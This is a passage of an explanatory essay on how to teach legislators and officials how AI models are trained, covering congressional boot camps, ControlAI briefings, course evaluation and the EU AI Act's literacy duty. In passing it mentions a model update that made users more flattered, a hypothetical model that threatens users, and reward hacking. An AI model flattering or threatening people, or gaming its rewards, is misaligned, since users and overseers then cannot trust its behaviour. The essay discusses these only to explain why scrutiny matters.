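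Comparing a model to "a student taught to the test" shows that a high score does not always mean the intended skill, and it usefully prompts people to ask what was on the test. However, a student who crams knows there is a subject behind the exam and decides to ignore it, whereas a model need not know or decide anything of the kind. The comparison also implies that the exam is the only problem. The CoinRun agent went wrong even though its reward was correct, but someone who knew only this comparison would try to write a better test and might not think of varying the training levels.

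Longer explanations can introduce mistakes of their own. VandeHei (2026), in *AI 101*, a guide for readers of the news site Axios, writes that a language model "eats everything on the internet" before people, and increasingly AI itself, train it further. The guide is better than most at separating the initial training on text, which teaches imitation, from the later training that produces a chatbot. But "everything" leaves out that developers select and filter their data, so readers may not know to ask about those choices. VandeHei also says the later training makes models behave more like us. This is roughly true of training on human preferences, but training on checkable tasks rewards whatever passes the check, whether or not a person would do it that way.

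VandeHei correctly says that nobody can fully explain how a model arrives at a specific answer, but wrongly attributes this to randomness, saying that a model, like a brain, has limitless inputs and "randomly decides its output". A program that draws lottery numbers is random, and any programmer can explain it. Turning off a language model's randomness would make its answers more repeatable but no easier to explain, because they would still depend on billions of parameters that nobody set by hand.

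A politician who repeats a comparison will probably leave out the caveats, so a teacher should choose one that does little harm without them. For someone approving a product, the comparison to a student taking a test is probably best, because it leads them to ask how the model was scored. "Grown, not built" is more useful in the first few minutes with someone who believes that engineers wrote the model's behaviour.

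### A syllabus of questions

An official can judge a supplier's answer without calculating a gradient, so a short syllabus can pair each idea with one question. A learner has understood the idea when they can ask the question about an unfamiliar system and recognise a poor answer.

| Idea | Question for the developer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training improves whatever the developers score | What did you score at each stage, and who set the standard? | "We trained it to be helpful." |
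| Several rules can fit the same examples | What easier rule would have done as well in training, and where did you test the difference? | "It got 95% on questions we held back." |
| Narrow training can change behaviour broadly | After the last round of training, what did you test outside the product's own subject? | "We only added 500 examples." |
| Some weaknesses last and others fade | What causes this weakness, and when did you last check for it? | "The next version will fix that." |
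| A clean test puts a limit on the failure rate but does not make it zero | How many independent trials did you run, on which version, and how many failed? | "We found no problems." |
| A safety argument depends on assumptions | Which assumption would change your conclusion if it were false, and how would you find out? | "It passed all our tests." |
| Experts are often wrong about what a model will do | What did you predict before the test, and what surprised you? | "It went as expected," with nothing in writing |

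This is too much for one meeting. ControlAI's briefings last about 45 minutes, and a commenter on leticiagarcia's post relays civil servants' advice to make one key point to a politician, or two at most. In that time a teacher could cover the first two rows properly. The questions in those rows apply to almost any system that learns from examples, and an official who can ask them will often discover that the others are needed too.

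Learners should then practise on a system the teacher has not discussed. Suppose a city wants to buy a program that ranks photographs of potholes by urgency. The supplier trained it on five years of repair records to predict which holes the crews mended first. In 92% of the pairs of photographs held back from training, it picks the hole that the crews mended first.

Understanding these two rows lets a learner ask questions that someone who can only repeat that AI is grown could not. A learner who understands the first row will ask why the crews worked in that order. If they went first to the streets where residents complained most, training rewarded the program for recognising those streets, and it may give a low rank to a dangerous hole elsewhere. A learner who understands the second row will ask for tests on photographs of deep holes in quiet streets and shallow holes in streets with many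 complaints, because ranking by damage and ranking by street give opposite results there.

### What existing programmes offer

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) runs a three-day boot camp in California for staff of members and committees of the US Congress. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* gives attendance figures for 2022 to 2024 and shows that the numbers from each party were nearly equal. Stanford HAI's booklet, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has biographies of the latest group.

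Stanford pays for travel, accommodation and meals. The costs per person in the table come from LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* for 2022, and from the Clerk of the House's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for one traveller in 2024 and *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). The 2025 form lists eight participants from the House, and a separate form from the Clerk adds a ninth. Neither form covers the Senate.

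| Year | Participants | Travel cost per person | Scheduled time on how AI models work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | $2,140 | – |
| 2023 | 32 | – | – |
| 2024 | 27 | $1,618 | 105 minutes |
| 2025 | At least 9 from the House | $1,525 | 45 minutes |
| 2026 | 24 | – | No separate session |

The costs exclude the teachers' time, which would add a good deal. The last column counts sessions on basic concepts, including gradient descent, and a 2024 session on large general-purpose models. The 2026 agenda instead has an hour each on data and computer chips. Speakers may still have explained training in passing, and the opening talk on human-centred AI grew from 30 minutes in 2025 to an hour in 2026. Some of the 2026 group, such as a former partner at a firm that helps companies adopt AI, would not have needed an introduction to the basic concepts. Others worked mainly on health, energy or public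 spending and might well have benefited from one.

The organisers deliberately leave out practical work on models. Russell Wald of Stanford HAI told VentureBeat, in *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI*, that programmes that ask people to get out their laptops and build a model are "counterproductive". He wanted participants to understand what the technology is, what it can and cannot do, and how it affects society. This is sensible if building a model means spending an afternoon on software, but learners can try training without a computer. They could each give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to ten answers from a benefits assistant, add up the votes to see which answers training would favour, and only then find out which answers were wrong.

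Wald also prefers to hold the course far from Washington, where participants' daily lives would interrupt it. Other universities have gone to Washington to teach. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that experts from Johns Hopkins University met about 50 congressional staffers there, nearly twice as many as went to Stanford that year. Employers could release staffers for a day more easily than for a trip to California, but one day leaves little time for practice.

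One-to-one briefings can reach the legislators themselves. Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. According to leticiagarcia, parliamentarians and their staff liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions", which they may be reluctant to ask in front of colleagues. But the briefings take a lot of work. lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign, estimates that more than 160 meetings took about three full-time advisers 16 months. That is about nine days of one adviser's time per meeting, including the time spent arranging it.

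Written explanations cost much less per reader. A busy politician can finish VandeHei's guide in one short sitting, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes much longer to read but contains far more evidence. García Martínez points out that UK parliamentarians have small teams and little time for papers full of technical terms. A long report is therefore more likely to reach them through an adviser who has read it. Online courses can reach more people than any of these. InnovateUS has given free training to about 250,000 US public servants, but a large course cannot easily adapt to what each person has misunderstood.

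Live demonstrations are memorable, which makes them risky as evidence. Suppose a model threatens its user in 1% of attempts at a certain task. A campaigner who runs the task 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one threat to show an audience. A company can pick one of the other attempts and show the model behaving perfectly. Both demonstrations are genuine, but neither shows how often the behaviour happens. A fairer demonstration would have the audience write down their predictions and then watch 20 unselected attempts.

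Crisis exercises teach people to make decisions under pressure. Stanford HAI (2025) advertised a three-hour simulation of the National Security Council, which advises the US president, but the hourly agenda attached to the House form includes no time for it. A benefits agency could run a simpler exercise in an hour. In this scenario, a charity reports that the agency's AI assistant has given three claimants the wrong appeal deadline, and officials must decide whether to switch it off, how to find anyone else affected, and who will contact them. They may discover that nobody in the room has the authority to switch it off. They will learn little about why the deadline was wrong unless the exercise also includes investigating how the assistant was trained.

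### From attendance to better decisions

Attendance is the easiest result to measure, but it doesn't show what participants learned. Stanford HAI's certificate of completion, for example, shows only that they took the course. Wald recalled a congressional intelligence committee staffer once saying that raising their knowledge of cybersecurity from three to five out of ten would be a service to the nation. This is a reasonable aim for a short course, but participants' ratings of their own knowledge cannot show whether the course achieved it.

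Participants' confidence and satisfaction are also weak evidence of learning. Parliamentarians often told leticiagarcia that they had learned a great deal, but leticiagarcia notes that they are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. ControlAI therefore looks for actions, especially public support for its campaign statement. More than 100 parliamentarians had supported it by February 2026, and lgonza counted 125 by May.

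García Martínez calls parliamentarians' support for the statement a verifiable sign that they understand the issue and care about it, but it is better evidence that they care than that they understand. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders want to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A parliamentarian could sign it out of respect for those people while still believing that engineers program every behaviour, or could understand training well and refuse to sign because they disagree about the regulation.

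Suppose that 60% of those who understand the issue sign and 40% of those who do not, and that half of all parliamentarians understand it at the end of their briefing. The chance that someone who signs understands it is then:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.60

The signature has raised the chance only from 50% to 60%. Asking each parliamentarian one question about an unfamiliar system would be much more informative.

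According to lgonza, the campaign also led to two debates in the House of Lords and contributed to a proposed amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This is evidence that parliamentarians acted after being briefed, but whether they made better decisions depends on the merits of the amendment. García Martínez also attributes the growing interest to other causes, including more visible harm from AI and its rapid progress.

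A controlled study could separate the effect of a course from these other influences. Field's experiment on AI experts was controlled, but it measured their opinions rather than their knowledge. To measure decisions, researchers could randomly choose which officials take a course now and which take it later, then give both groups the same proposals from imaginary suppliers, some of which contain a serious flaw. With invented results, the outcome might be:

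| Officials | Objected to flawed proposals | Objected to sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 40% | 20% |
| Trained | 60% | 50% |

The course mainly made officials more suspicious. Trained officials objected to 60% of the flawed proposals, compared with 40% for untrained officials, but they also objected to 50% of the sound ones, compared with 20%. Their objections were therefore less informative. An objection from an untrained official doubles the odds that a proposal is flawed, while one from a trained official multiplies them by only 1.2. A study must include sound proposals, because results from flawed ones alone would suggest that the course had worked. A course should also teach people to recognise a good answer as well as a bad one.

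Small courses are hard to evaluate in this way. If each official reviews one flawed proposal and training raises the share who spot the flaw from 40% to 60%, researchers need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Splitting Stanford's largest class, which had 32 people, into two groups would give them only about a 20% chance. Having each official review several proposals would help, as would combining several years' classes. A programme as large as InnovateUS's could easily find enough people.

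### What European law requires

The original 2024 text of Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act required organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. AI literacy means the skills and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening this duty in a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have replaced the requirement with encouragement. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on the package in May 2026. The final law, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus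 on AI has been published* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026.

The final version keeps a weaker duty. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the German learning platform AI Campus, explains that organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but do not have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level. AI Campus welcomed the change as pragmatic. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same package postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The literacy duty therefore applies to some systems before their more detailed safety rules do.

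If the benefits agency were in the EU, the duty would cover the caseworkers who handle the assistant's referrals and the officials who oversee it. The agency would have to take steps to help them learn, but it could probably comply by running a course, even if nobody understood it. A more useful course would end by asking caseworkers to mark a few of the assistant's answers, including some wrong ones, so the agency could see who needed more help. The duty applies to people because their organisation develops or uses AI, so it doesn't require legislators to understand the systems they regulate.

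### Objections to teaching officials

A little knowledge can make people overconfident. In Yu and colleagues' survey, the computing students' greater concern about named risks did not carry over to realistic scenarios. Similarly, an official who has learned the phrase "reward hacking" might use it often but miss a case of it in a contract. This is a good reason to teach questions rather than conclusions such as "AI cannot be controlled" or "AI only predicts the next word". Questions are safer because the learner has to wait for an answer, which may be reassuring.

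Teachers can measure overconfidence by asking learners how sure they are of each test answer. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right 60% of the time can see that they are overconfident. Leaving officials untrained would not make them cautious, because people already tend to read too much into a model's successes.

Those who offer to teach policymakers usually want something from them. In *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, Moore (2025) describes sponsored trips on which congressional staff met companies including Google and Meta, and says watchdog organisations are usually missing from the agendas. Stanford's 2025 speakers included OpenAI's chief financial officer and policy staff from Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, spoke at a dinner. Universities have interests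 too, and the introduction to Stanford's 2026 booklet calls for sustained investment in academic research.

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support its campaign in the same meetings where it teaches them about AI. The assessment by lgonza has a similar problem, since its writers acknowledge that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They calculate that the UK government's science and technology department had nearly nine times as many AI meetings with industry as with everyone else. They accept that such meetings are part of a minister's job and don't prove undue influence, but the imbalance is still a reason for officials to look for teachers outside industry.

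Very few people who could teach officials about AI have no stake in it, so officials should compare what opposing sides tell them. For example, OpenAI and ControlAI agree that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so officials can rely on that claim. But they disagree about whether companies should build much more powerful systems, and officials should ask both for evidence on that question.

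It also helps to keep the lesson separate from any request to the policymaker. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A campaigner would have an answer ready, but a neutral teacher can also answer, by suggesting that the parliamentarian put the syllabus's first question to a minister who is about to buy an AI system.

Course material also goes out of date. A lecturer who told officials in July 2025 how badly AI did on the hardest FrontierMath problems would have had to correct the slide within about a year. Explanations can go out of date too, as "autocomplete" was a fairer description before developers trained models so heavily on checkable tasks. Lecturers should date every claim about what models can do and spend most of their time on ideas that change slowly. For example, asking what the developers scored in training would have been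 as useful before OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, as it is for a model released today.

Some people would rather have governments employ experts than train officials. An expert can read a system card in detail and notice what is missing from it, which no three-day course can teach. Hiring one can be quick. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher, had a panel interview for a science fellowship on 15 August 2023, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August to advise Senator Mark Kelly on AI. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes similar placements, including a data scientist on the Senate's homeland security committee.

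Even when policymakers rely on experts, somebody has to choose the experts, decide which problems to give them and judge between them when they disagree. An official who believes that engineers program every behaviour might ask an expert to inspect the source code and never mention the reward used in training. Many UK parliamentarians have too small a staff to include a specialist, although several offices could share one.

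Experts also leave their posts. Wagstaff, for example, advised Kelly only until 2024. In August 2026, the senator's office sent a legislative assistant to Stanford. The assistant had worked in the office for four years and covers AI along with banking, immigration and several other subjects. Stanford reserves its places for permanent staff and does not accept fellows. If the benefits agency hires a specialist for a year, it should have the specialist write down the reason for each test and work through a few results with the officials who will stay. When the supplier next retrains the AI assistant, those officials will have to decide which tests to repeat and whether the results are good enough.
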